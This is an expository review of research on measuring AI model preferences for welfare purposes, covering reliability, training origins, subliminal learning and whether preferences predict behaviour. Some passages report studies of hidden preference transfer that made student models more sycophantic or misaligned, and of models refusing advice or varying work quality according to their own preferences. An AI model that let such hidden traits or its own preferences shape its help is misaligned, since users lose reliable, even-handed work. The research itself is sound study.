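A welfare researcher may care only about which outcomes a model prefers, not how it differs from other models. In that case, the order that all models share counts as part of the preference, and the differences between instruments that all models show count toward the instrument's share. With Hung's variances, that share is (0.3124 + 0.1963) / (0.3124 + 0.1963 + 0.1883 + 0.0279), or about 70 percent. The reliability of the five-instrument study rises from 0.35 to 0.65, and reaching 0.80 would take about 11 instruments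 instead of 38. One instrument used once would have a reliability of only 0.21.

These calculations also treat the instruments as interchangeable, which they may not be. Forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and the two ramps correlated at 0.86. But forced choice correlated at only 0.01 with the numerical ramp and −0.29 with the verbal one. In forced choice, the model picks the better outcome, while the ramps test how much of an outcome it will accept in a game about points. If only one of these methods measured preferences well, its disagreement with the other would be no reason to distrust it.

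The negative correlation may also be a mistake. Hung had to write the wording for the favourable end of the verbal ramp, and can't completely rule out that its scores are reversed. But the share stayed between 81 and 93 percent whichever single instrument was left out, so the main result does not depend on the verbal ramp.

Researchers would need independent evidence to decide which instrument is best, such as what a model does when its choice has consequences. Hung designed a task to test this, in which one option carried a penalty or a reward, but never ran it. All five instruments in the analysis therefore measure stated preferences, and the study can't show whether revealed preferences depend on the prompt as much as stated preferences do.

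The analysis also needed a score in every cell, so Hung had to drop three of the eight models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a usable answer in only 63.3 percent of cases and refused in 18.4 percent. Every exchange rate it gave was zero, so those answers did not rank the outcomes. Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3 also had missing scores. Losing Claude is particularly unfortunate because Anthropic publishes welfare assessments of its models and has promised to ask each one about its retirement.

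With only five models left, the reliability estimate is rough. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the same method to five models' safety scores and got a reliability of 0.25, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. Hung's main share is probably more certain than the reliability estimate, since it stayed between 78 and 93 percent whichever model Hung removed.

### The outcomes that survived

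Hung also analysed each outcome separately, and human oversight had the highest reliability, at 0.894. Its variance was 0.154 between models and 0.047 for differences that depended on the instrument. If one model was more willing than another to accept human oversight, a different set of instruments would probably show the same difference. The next highest reliabilities were 0.769 for criticism and 0.746 for the properties of a successor model. Because human oversight is the highest of 15 estimates, some of its lead may be luck, and a repeat of the study would probably produce a lower figure.

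Four outcomes had a reliability of zero: deletion of the model's weights, a reduction in its computing power, memory between conversations, and the freedom to leave a distressing conversation. Models may still care about these outcomes. If every model disliked deletion equally, there would be no difference between models to measure, and the reliability would also be zero. But the differences that depended on the instrument were larger for deletion than for any other outcome, so a claim that one model minds deletion more than another needs evidence from more than one instrument.

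Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3, two of the dropped models, started from the same pretrained weights and differ only in their post-training. If pretraining determined their preferences, they should order the outcomes similarly, but the correlation between their orderings was only 0.05. Llama's ordering correlated much more strongly with those of models with entirely different weights, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro (0.60) and GLM 5.2 (0.58).

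This result fits Hung's prediction that preferences would follow post-training. But Hermes gave usable answers to only 37.1 percent of prompts, often because it ran past the length limit, and its correlation with every other model was 0.26 or less. Measurement error weakens correlations. If only a quarter of the variance in Hermes's scores reflected its preferences, they would correlate at about 0.5 with the scores of a perfectly measured model that had identical preferences. Hung therefore can't tell whether Hermes's preferences differ from Llama's or are similar but poorly measured, and proposes running the pair again with a higher length limit.

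## How much of the answer comes from training data?

A language model's weights begin as random numbers, and before training it writes random tokens. It is therefore more useful to ask what preferences training produced, and it makes no sense to subtract the effects of training and call whatever remains the model's real preference.

Suppose a developer's post-training data included the question "Would you rather debug a program or summarise an article?" thousands of times, always with the answer "Debug a program", and the finished model gives that answer every time. If the model also chooses debugging when the options have invented names, when the question comes up in the middle of other work, and when summarising earns a slightly larger reward, then training has caused a preference, much as years of living with one brand did for the shoppers who moved between regions. If the model instead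 chooses at random as soon as the wording changes, it has only learned an answer. Training is then a confound, because it produced the reply that an experimenter would take as evidence of a wider disposition.

The difference between a memorised answer and a preference is one of degree. A model that has learned a single answer has a disposition to give it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses the behaviourist view that desires consist entirely of dispositions to behave, so artificial systems can have them. Some philosophers add that a desire also influences what its owner pays attention to. Neither view requires a desire to have a particular origin, but a single memorised sentence is a poor candidate for a desire on either view.

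A developer could train a model to like whatever work is profitable, and satisfying that preference might do the model no good. This is a reason to be careful about using preferences to measure welfare, but the preference would still exist, as it would in a person raised to want very little.

Training can also produce one broad disposition that an experimenter mistakes for another. Tagliabue and Dung point out that models trained to be helpful may give the answer they expect the user to want. A model that picks debugging for this reason has a real and general tendency to please, but may have no preference for debugging. *Some promising research directions in AI welfare* raises the related hypothesis that training makes models prefer helpful and harmless tasks so strongly that all their other preferences are tiny by comparison. If so, a measured preference between two harmless tasks might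 be mostly noise.

### Why equal rewards don't reach the weights

In the design for debugging (task P) and summarising (task Q), position and the invented words varied between runs, so averaging removed their effects, but the model's weights were the same in every run. If pretraining on text about debugging raised the log-odds of picking P by 0.9, it did so in all four cells, and the average of 1.2 still includes that 0.9. The experimenter can't tell how much of the 1.2, if any, comes from this exposure.

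Stubbs and Pliskoff's schedule has the same limit, since it could not change what the pigeons had eaten before the experiment. An experimenter could make the session unequal by adding trials of Q until the model picked each task half the time. This would measure how much recent exposure it takes to offset the model's leaning, but it would not show where the leaning came from.

To isolate the effect of training exposure, a researcher needs to compare cases in which exposure differs. These can be topics within one training corpus, stages of one model's training, or models trained on different data.

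### Counting names in the training text

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, studied OLMo, a family of models whose complete training text is public. They indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens and counted mentions of each entity in a large sample of people, places, organisations, artworks and products. For each type, they kept the 200 most mentioned entities and the 200 least mentioned, 2,000 in total. They then had OLMo judge which of two entities was more popular and used the Bradley–Terry method to turn its answers into scores.

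The scores from the 32-billion-parameter model had an average rank correlation of 0.795 with the counts. Views of each entity's Wikipedia page correlated with the counts at 0.755. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the model's judgements follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity. But testing that conclusion requires the correlation between the judgements and the page views, which they do not report.

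Both correlations are also high partly because the entities come from the two extremes of exposure. A score that perfectly separated the famous from the obscure but ordered each group at random would have a correlation of 0.75. Within the groups, the model's scores correlated with exposure at only 0.509 for the frequent names and 0.308 for the rare ones. Exposure therefore predicts whether OLMo scores a name as famous much better than it predicts the order within each group.

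These are judgements of popularity, not preferences. A model that learns which names are famous from how often they appear in its training data will usually be right, but it could still recommend the less famous option.

### Naming one brand and recommending another

Models often name one brand but pick another. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories. In a separate conversation, each model recommended brands and then said which one it would pick. The most common answer changed in 26 categories, including from Nike to Brooks for running shoes and from Google to DuckDuckGo for search engines. The brands that models named were market leaders, which presumably appear more often in pretraining text than the brands they picked, although Parikh did not count how often either appeared.

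The recommendation may still come from pretraining, because a model learns which words follow which phrases as well as how common each word is. The base version of Tulu 3, an open model, completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples. When the sentence began "A well-known web browser is", it wrote Chrome in 10. Counting how often each name appears in the training data would not reveal this difference.

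Parikh then tracked the picks in three open models whose developers had released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) after each stage of training. Each checkpoint chose from the same short list, which included the brand that models usually name and the brand they usually pick. In supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, a model learns from examples of good answers. This stage changed the usually picked brand's share against the usually named brand by at most six percentage points. In the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns from pairs of answers to make the one marked as better more likely. DPO raised the same share by 24, 11 and 16 points in the three models.

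The DPO data can't have taught these picks directly. Parikh searched 260,000 pairs of answers from OLMo 3's DPO data for relevant requests for advice. In the matching pairs, the brand that models usually pick appeared three times in the better answer and once in the worse one. Training also changed choices that didn't involve brands. When OLMo 3 7B chose a sauce, the probability of pesto rose from 5 percent in the base model to 27 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 67 percent after DPO.

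This looks like a wider disposition, because the model had almost no answers about brands to memorise. Parikh suspects it comes from the models that judged which answers were better. GPT-4o was the judge for Tulu 3. Where GPT-4o and Tulu's base model favoured different brands, DPO moved Tulu's pick towards GPT-4o's by 8 points (90 percent interval 2 to 14). The evidence is indirect, because Parikh had to use a newer release of GPT-4o than the one that judged the data.

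The timing is also less certain than the size of the overall change. When Parikh sampled replies from OLMo 3 7B instead of reading its token scores, the picks changed in the later reinforcement learning stage. The three models come from one laboratory and share much of their training recipe. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports a different pattern in Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, where supervised fine-tuning generally established values and preference optimisation rarely changed them. It also found that different preference optimisation methods could produce different values from the same data. Researchers therefore can't assume that one stage is responsible for every preference.

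Parikh's result is also a reason to be cautious about calling a preference emergent, as Wang and colleagues call the preference for leisure. Training on the DPO data made a model more likely to pick Brooks, even though nothing in the data gave it an obvious reason to.

### Why a model keeps choosing 17

A choice between numbers is a simpler case, because no number is more useful or pleasant than another. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) compares the base and post-trained versions of 15 models when asked for a random integer. Ansari calculated the probability of every possible answer from the token scores, so the results contain no sampling error. Post-training made the probabilities less even in all 15 models.

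Post-training can change a model's probabilities drastically. For numbers from 1 to 30, 13.5 percent of the base Gemma 3 4B's probability would have to be moved to make every number equally likely. For the post-trained version, the figure is 96.6 percent, because it put practically all of its probability on 17.

Post-training raised the probability of 17 in ten of the 15 pairs and lowered it in five, so it did not give the models a shared preference for 17. The post-trained models did all tend to avoid certain numbers. They almost never chose multiples of 10, which the base models chose about as often as other numbers, or the ends of the range, which the base models already chose less often than the rest.

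A comparison like this needs matched prompts, which are hard to write because base models continue text instead of answering requests. Ansari gave the base models two worked examples to continue and gave the post-trained models a request in chat format with the start of the answer already written. Some of the difference between the versions may therefore come from the prompts. Parikh had a similar difficulty with base models.

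Finding the part of a model that influences its choice does not show where the choice came from. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, which gave 17 a probability of 0.79 among the numbers from 1 to 30. They increased the activity of a single neuron just before the model answered one version of the prompt. This changed only the second digit of the answer, from 17 to 15.

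In another test, Huang and Liu extended the range to 40 and set the same neuron's activity to zero. Over 16 new wordings, the share of replies that were 17 rose from 2 percent to 77 percent. The initial 2 percent suggests that Qwen3-4B tended to give 17 in response to certain questions rather than in general. Huang and Liu say that the origin of this tendency in training remains unknown. A neuron that affects a choice could have acquired its role from a frequent phrase in pretraining, from post-training, or from both.

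### Copying preferences from descriptions of people

Much of a model's training data describes what people choose, so the model may be copying some of its choices from them. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested this with two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that the currencies were worth exactly the same, but that people had been found to prefer, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. In other sessions, they told the models that people preferred the Tanas.

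Each model then chose between a safe amount and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. The safe amount was 10, 8 or 5 coins of one currency. A model that takes 5 coins gives up half of the lottery's average payoff. If it does so only when the coins are Tenits, it is accepting fewer coins to get the currency it prefers, at least within the story of the prompt. Both models chose the safe amount more often when it was in the currency people preferred. This effect shrank as the safe amount fell.

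Following the crowd can be sensible, because the preferred currency might have an advantage that the prompt leaves out. Yechiam and Tarabeih therefore ran a second experiment in which people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who valued the two currencies equally would make the same choice, so it is almost no evidence of which one people like. The models still treated it as evidence that Tenits were better. However, the prompt also included a statement that people tend to treat the currencies differently, which could reasonably have led a model to interpret the examples as showing a preference.

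The same researchers found that models became more averse to losses after reading a scientific abstract that reported strong loss aversion in people, even though the abstract described it as a bias. But the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so they may have been following that instruction.

The experimenters invented currencies such as Tenits, which no model had read about before, unlike dollars and yen. Reversing the description reversed the preference, so the description must have caused it. The experiments show that models can copy a preference from a description in the context window, but they don't show how many of their preferences models acquired that way in training.

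Invented names are also less effective when they refer to something familiar. In the debugging experiment, "velm" has no associations at first, but after four trials the model is likely to associate it with debugging and everything it has read about debugging. The new word removes the effect of exposure to the old word, but the effect of exposure to the activity remains in the weights.

### Preferences passed on through unrelated data

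Even a complete record of the training text may not reveal the source of a preference. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although its training data never mentioned them.

Early results suggested that the teacher and student had to start from the same weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small base models whose starting weights and order of training data they could vary separately. They trained each teacher to favour an animal, had it write numbers, and trained a student on them. Control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table gives the share of students that were more likely to name the animal than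 every control student, and the typical increase among those students.

| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Students above every control | Median increase in those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

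The effect therefore does not require shared starting weights, but sharing them makes it much larger. The increase in the last row is usually tiny, although the largest was 61 points.

Tang and colleagues also studied how number sequences can pass a preference for an animal from teacher to student. They replaced every number the teacher had written with a random draw, keeping only how often each number occurred. Pythia students trained on these sequences still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the original effect, so much of the signal was in how often the teacher used each number, not in the order. In four OLMo models, only 5 to 36 percent of the effect remained.

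*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports a related effect in the kind of data used for DPO. Its experiments selected pairs of answers from an existing dataset according to how a hidden instruction, such as one to flatter the user, changed a teacher's outputs. The selected pairs seemed unrelated to the instruction, but training on them made students more sycophantic or more misaligned than training on a random selection did. The effect also appeared when the student and teacher were different models. This makes Parikh's suspicion about the judges more plausible but does not confirm it.

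Most of this research concerns simple traits. According to Nature Asia's summary of their published paper, Cloud and colleagues consider favourite animals and trees simplistic and do not know how well more complex traits would transfer. If a student model names owls as its favourite animal, that answer alone doesn't show whether it would also choose to write about owls or give up points to do so.

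### One set of weights, opposite preferences

Counting exposures is also limited because the same training can support opposite choices. Gilg and colleagues found a slightly negative correlation between the scores of Gemma-3-27B's default assistant and those of its "evil" persona, even though both personas used the same weights and so had the same training exposure.

Pretraining text contains the words of many kinds of people and fictional characters, which probably explains how one model can imitate such different preferences. If so, an assistant's preference for debugging depends on who in that text enjoyed debugging and whether post-training made the assistant resemble them, as well as on how much of the text was about debugging.

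The personas may still share some machinery. Gilg and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicted the assistant's task scores from the model's internal activity. When they applied this formula to the evil persona's activity, the predictions correlated with that persona's own scores at 0.243. This correlation is weak, but it should have been about −0.146 if the formula had only predicted what the assistant likes. The formula seems to pick up something closer to whether the current persona favours a task than to the task's content.

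The researchers also used the formula to change the model's choices. They pushed the model's activity in the formula's direction on the text of one task and in the opposite direction on the text of the other. The default assistant's chance of picking the first task ranged from about 1 percent to 99 percent, depending on which way they pushed. The method worked nearly as well for six other personas.

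These results may not extend to personas that come from training instead of a prompt. A formula fitted to the default assistant in Qwen-3.5-122B was useless for a version fine-tuned to be sadistic, and vice versa. Pushing the activity in the sadistic version also did not control its choices in the same way.

### Training siblings on different data

The most direct way to measure the effect of an exposure is to train copies of one model with different amounts of it. Hung's comparison of Llama and Hermes was a rough version of this, but Hermes produced too few usable answers.

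Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the training themselves in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagreed, such as Democrats and Republicans. For each pair of groups, they made 11 sets of training data, varying the first group's share of the answers from 0 to 100 percent. They trained copies of three base models on these sets and measured how often each copy's answers matched each group's.

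The study separated learned answers from a wider disposition by training the models on paraphrases of only half the questions. On that half, the models exaggerated the imbalance in the training data. If 70 percent of the training answers were Democratic, more than 70 percent of a model's answers were. On the other half, the models also moved towards the more common group, but by less, and the movement levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70 percent of the data. Most of the effect was therefore specific to the questions in training, but some of it was a general leaning. One possible explanation is that the training pushed the models towards a persona with a particular politics, already available from pretraining.

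Reasoning before answering reduced the exaggeration, so that a model's answers roughly matched the mixture in its data. It did not remove the leaning.

The order of training also mattered. Liu and colleagues started with copies that already favoured one party and trained them further on balanced data. A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought them close to neutral, while DPO left them near where they started. For DPO to neutralise a strongly partisan copy, a clear majority of the opinions in the data had to come from the other party. The latest training data is therefore not enough to explain a model's preferences.

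Models with the same preferences can have different training histories. Liu and colleagues compared models that were neutral after two stages of training. They told each model to ignore earlier instructions and give the other party's answer. Models that had also been neutral after the first stage changed 58 percent of the answers that could change, while models that had first been Democratic changed 5 percent. An experimenter who counted only ordinary answers would have considered these models alike. Schulz found something similar in pairs that had received the same rewards but later learned at different speeds.

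Early exposure can have an effect that tests don't detect until the model is trained further. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two copies of a model whose final 500 million tokens of pretraining were either ordinary web text or text about safety. After the same supervised fine-tuning, the copies refused harmful requests at similar rates, 89.5 percent for the web copy and 88.2 percent for the safety copy. Further training made both refuse less often, but the safety copy's refusal rate fell by less.

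### When the training damages what it measures

Training a model on new text can weaken its preferences in general, so a difference between siblings is not always an effect of what the text was about. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained finished assistants on invented documents meant to give them a particular trait, such as concern for animals. They then measured how decisively the models chose between pairs from an unrelated set of 500 outcomes. Their measure is the average of

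|2P − 1|,

where P is the estimated probability that the model prefers the first outcome of a pair. It is 0 if every choice is a coin toss and 1 if the model always makes the same choice.

For Qwen3-14B, the measure fell from 0.65 to 0.33. If every pair were equally decisive, the preference would have fallen from 83 percent to 67 percent. The models also became worse at telling fact from fiction. Qwen's estimate of the chance that Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, is real rose from 3 percent to 53 percent, although the documents were unrelated to the company.

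If an experimenter trains one sibling on texts about debugging and leaves the other alone, the trained one might therefore show a weaker preference for summarising. The experimenter could conclude that it had come to like debugging, when training might only have weakened all its preferences. Comparing the trained sibling with one trained on equally long texts about an unrelated subject would help separate the two explanations. Tang and colleagues did something similar by training their control students on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

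Nutter and colleagues propose reducing the damage with a method they call grafting. They train the base model on the documents, record how its weights change, and add the same changes to the finished assistant. This approximates including the documents in pretraining, without having to repeat post-training. Qwen's decisiveness fell to 0.45 with grafting, compared with 0.33 under the usual method. In the larger Llama 3.3 70B, it fell from 0.85 to 0.73 with grafting, compared with 0.42 under the usual method. But grafting also weakened the intended traits, especially in Llama, at least before a second stage of training. If a grafted sibling shows no change in preference, the graft may have been too weak to produce one.

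### What a sibling experiment on task choice would need

Liu and colleagues studied opinions, but the same approach would work for debugging and summarising. Researchers could train copies of a base model on the same amount of text, with debugging making up 20, 50 or 80 percent of it and summarising the rest. Every copy would then receive identical post-training and take the test with invented words, equal points and a recorded history. If the log-odds of picking debugging were 0.3, 1.2 and 2.1 respectively, each additional 30 percentage points of debugging text would have raised them by 0.9.

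Exposure would still affect the middle group's result of 1.2, because all the copies share the original pretraining and no mixture of text is obviously neutral. An equal split by tokens is not an equal split by documents, and a forum post about a crashing program may count as exposure to debugging even if nobody in it fixes anything. The experiment can measure how much a change in exposure alters the choice, but it has no neutral baseline from which to measure a preference.

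To find out whether the copies had learned a specific answer or a broader disposition from the extra text, the researchers would also have to offer them tasks that the text did not cover. They could ask each copy to choose between finding the mistake in a recipe and shortening the recipe. If the copies trained on more debugging text chose to look for the mistake more often, their training would have produced something broader than a habit of choosing to debug programs.

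## Do consistent choices predict anything else the model does?

A researcher who can't train sibling models may never learn where a model's preferences came from, but can still check whether its choices are consistent. Economists have a standard test for this that uses only the choices and the prices of the options.

Suppose a shopper buys apples and pears on two days. On Monday, apples cost £1 each and pears £2. She buys 2 apples and 4 pears for £10, although 6 apples and 1 pear would have cost only £8. On Tuesday, apples cost £2 and pears £1. She buys 6 apples and 1 pear for £13, although Monday's basket would have cost £8. No fixed ranking of the two baskets can explain both purchases, and she can't be indifferent between them either, because the cheaper basket would have left her money for more fruit.

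The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out such contradictions, including those that involve a chain of purchases. If the shopper's purchases reveal that she prefers basket A to B and B to C, the axiom treats her as preferring A to C. She must then never buy C when A costs less.

Real choices often break the axiom slightly, so economists also grade the violations. The critical cost efficiency index measures how far every budget must shrink before the contradiction disappears. Monday's purchase reveals a preference only because the £8 basket was within the £10 budget. If both budgets shrink to just under 80 percent, the £8 basket no longer fits on Monday, and the contradiction disappears. Removing Tuesday's preference would require shrinking the budget to below 8/13, or 62 percent, but removing one of the two preferences is enough. The index is therefore 0.8, the larger of the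 two thresholds. A shopper who never contradicts herself scores 1.

Contradictory choices can lose money. If the prices kept alternating, a trader could buy each basket on the day it cost £8 and sell it to her on the day she pays £10 or £13, making £7 on sales of £23. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites work by Chadwick and colleagues, who constructed trades and bets that exploit language models in this way. For example, suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 60 percent and the chance of no rain at 50 percent. It should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket that returns £1 if it rains, and 50p for one that returns £1 if it doesn't. If it buys both, it pays £1.10 and gets back £1 whether or not it rains.

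Andrews proposes measuring inconsistency to test models and penalizing it in training. The proposal relies on a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat, which states that purchases satisfy the axiom if and only if some utility function explains all of them. But the theorem allows almost any utility function, and Andrews stresses that a model could pass every test while pursuing terrible aims.

A model can also pass by following a mechanical rule. A model that spends its whole budget on the first good in the list scores a perfect 1 if the order never changes, because someone who cared only about that good would buy the same things. A model that always spends half its budget on each good also scores 1. According to Andrews, an earlier study by Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's average scores in choices between two goods were above 0.997, higher than people's. Such a score is good evidence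 against random choice, but it doesn't show whether the model has a preference or is following a simple rule for dividing money.

### A preference that training put there

More capable models tend to contradict themselves less, but the experiments in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* suggest that this is not a sign that they have preferences of their own. Buchanan and Foster had 12 models choose between investment portfolios, giving each portfolio's expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the returns vary. When a model preferred portfolio A to B and B to C, it usually preferred A to C as well. After correction for position bias, 11 of the models did so in at least 95.7 percent of cases, including four that did so in every case. Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 85.7 percent of cases, and a model choosing at random would do so in 50 percent.

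The models did worse on another test of consistency. Adding a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than the other two shouldn't change the odds between them, but it did in every model. Gemma 4 31B averaged 0.122 on this test, where 1 means no effect. For a single pair, that score corresponds to a shift of about 2.7 in log-odds, which would turn an even choice into a 94 percent preference.

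To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster assumed that a model values a portfolio at

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation, and β measures how strongly the model dislikes risk. They then fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards two values of β that they had chosen in advance, 0.0001 and 0.0045. On new pairs of portfolios, the copies had estimated values of 0.00009 and 0.0046.

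To show what these numbers mean, the last column of the table applies the fitted formula to a safe portfolio with a return of 8 percent and a standard deviation of 10 and to a risky one with a return of 12 percent and a standard deviation of 40.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Estimated β | Transitive choices | Predicted chance of picking the risky portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, main prompt | 0.0091 | 99.4% | 40% |
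| Original model, shorter prompt | 0.0002 | 100% | 52% |
| Copy trained towards 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 100% | 98% |
| Copy trained towards 0.0045 | 0.0046 | 95.8% | 9% |

The two trained copies make nearly opposite choices, and both are highly consistent. Training produced part of that consistency, because Buchanan and Foster also penalised cycles, position bias and changes in the odds when a third portfolio appeared. A developer who followed Andrews's proposal would be doing something similar, and a high score afterwards would show that the training had worked, not that the model had arrived at a stable view by itself.

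The first two rows of the table are more troubling, because the model is the same in both. A shorter prompt with the same portfolios changed the estimate of β by a factor of 60, yet the model's choices were almost perfectly transitive with either prompt. A transitivity test compares choices made with one wording, so it can't detect a preference that changes with the wording. It also treats an option chosen 52 percent of the time the same as one chosen 98 percent of the time, and the original model was close to indifferent between these two portfolios.

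### Consistent doctors and generous players

In a portfolio problem, the model is given all the relevant numbers. In medicine, it also has to judge how likely each diagnosis is, so its choices depend on its beliefs as well as its preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, separated the two by asking models for their probabilities along with their decisions. They then estimated what relative weights on the possible errors would best explain those decisions. For example, a doctor who treats a disease whenever its probability is above 10 percent acts as if missing a case were nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient.

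Across four areas of diagnosis, many models were fairly coherent but had significant weaknesses in describing their own objectives accurately and in adopting a different objective that a user specified. If a user says that the two errors are equally bad, the doctor in the example should raise the threshold to 50 percent. A model that stayed at 10 percent would still be perfectly consistent, but that would be of little use to the user. Andrews also cites an earlier paper by Yamin and colleagues, which found that the probabilities models state don't fully explain their decisions. Estimates of how heavily a model weighs each error have the same problem, since they take the stated probabilities as given.

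In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had ten models decide how much of a pot of money to offer another player. If that player refused the offer, the model's side kept everything, so a purely selfish player would offer nothing. Most of the models tended to offer close to half, and the size of the pot made no meaningful difference. Google's Gemma 3 was just as consistent, but it offered nothing or almost nothing.

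However, several models' offers depended on the role the prompt gave them. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 1 percent of the pot when it was advising a player called Player A, and about 44 percent when it took the role of Player A. A good adviser may put the client's interests first, so these two offers aren't necessarily contradictory. But the model offered about 16 percent when the prompt described the same game in the first person, with the model as a direct participant. The difference between 16 and 44 percent is harder to justify, since the model was deciding for itself in both versions.

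Cook and colleagues explain the near-equal offers with a standard formula for dislike of inequality. If p is the share that the model offers, its value is

v(p) = (1 − p) − α max(1 − 2p, 0) − β max(2p − 1, 0),

where α measures dislike of keeping more than half and β, which has nothing to do with the β for risk, measures dislike of giving away more than half. A third number, λ, sets how much chance enters the choice. They conclude that most of the models dislike inequality more than people usually do. For Mistral v0.3, the estimate of α was about 1.8, compared with 0.4 in a review of experiments on people.

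The offers alone can't support that comparison. As generosity increases, the value changes at a rate of 2α − 1 below an even split and −(1 + 2β) above it. The choice probabilities depend only on these two rates divided by λ, so setting α to 1, β to 0.5 and λ to 0.3 predicts exactly the same offers as setting them to 1.5, 1.5 and 0.6. This is an example of the general problem with Afriat's theorem, that quite different preferences can explain the same consistent choices.

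The models may also have been repeating material from their training data. When asked for reasons, Phi 4 cited game theory research on which offers people accept, and Gemma 3 cited rational self-interest. Cook and colleagues found that disguising the game, for instance as a currency exchange, made the models' offers more self-interested. In a more complex task, where models decided whether to accept a job or keep searching, their choices were harder to explain with any stable preference.

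A model's choices can be consistent because a developer trained it on a utility function or because it remembers the standard answer to a famous game. More choice tests won't distinguish between these explanations, but looking at what the model does when nobody asks it to choose may help.

### From preferences to advice

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute asked five unnamed frontier models to state a preference between every pair of 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, they measured how the models treated the same recipients when helping a user.

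When a user asked which of two recipients to donate to, the models' advice closely followed their preferences, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. The models also tended to give their favourites more when dividing a hypothetical $100,000 (0.80 to 0.91). These results matter to users, but they provide little evidence about whether preferences predict other kinds of behaviour, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. The advice prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own rankings.

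Refusals are more informative, since the prompt didn't ask for them. All five models refused to give donation advice more often when it involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. But a controversial recipient might rank low and also make a model cautious about giving any advice, which could produce the same pattern.

Slama and colleagues then tested whether a model's preferences affect the quality of its work. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the prompt said that correct answers would help the user win money for a particular recipient. Two of the five models were more accurate when the money would go to recipients they preferred. A third tended to be less accurate in that case, but the effect was significant in only one of two sets of questions. The other two models showed no significant relationship.

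Even the clearest effect was tiny. One model's accuracy rose from 88.9 percent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 percent for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The correlation between preference and accuracy was still 0.64, because correlation measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference, not by how much. The prompt also included the recipient's name, which could have affected the answers for reasons unrelated to preference.

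Finally, the models worked as agents on longer tasks, including research questions and computer security challenges. Slama and colleagues found no significant difference between each model's five favourite recipients and its five least favourite, but they acknowledge that the test could have missed a small effect. They ran each of 53 research questions five times per recipient, for 1,325 runs in each group. Even if every run were independent, the difference between the groups could have a standard error of about two percentage points, more than three times the 0.6-point effect on the yes-or-no questions. The security challenges, with only 16 tasks, were even less sensitive. The results rule out a large effect on agentic work but not one as small as 0.6 points.

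### A prize the model prefers

Zhou and Ackerman used tasks in which quality can vary more. They first had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities or animals of different species, and enacting various policies. They fitted utilities to these choices using Mazeika and colleagues' method, and correctly predicted about 94 percent of the choices left out of the fitting. By this standard, the models were very consistent.

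Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work was the best. Zhou and Ackerman made pairs of prompts that differed only in this outcome. One prompt used an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking, and the other used one from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two pieces of work in both orders, without seeing the outcomes.

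If preferences motivated the models, work done for the preferred prize should have won more often. It won 51.2 percent of the comparisons that had a winner, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Larger differences in utility didn't produce larger differences in quality. Letting the models reason first also made no difference on the essays, the only task tested this way.

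In three of the four sets of outcomes, however, even the less preferred prize saved lives, so a model might value both prizes enough to work hard for either. Zhou and Ackerman partly address this by comparing prizes of different utility with a competition that had no stated prize. Again, quality didn't rise with utility, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 people didn't improve the work.

### Were the models already trying their hardest?

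In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and solving small Sudoku puzzles. The models got 68.6 percent of the answers right when the prompt promised $0.50 for each correct one, and 68.1 percent when it said there was no payment. Belotti and colleagues argue that each query triggers a fixed computation, so the models have no effort to hold back. If so, a model can't respond to an incentive by working harder, however strong its preference for the reward.

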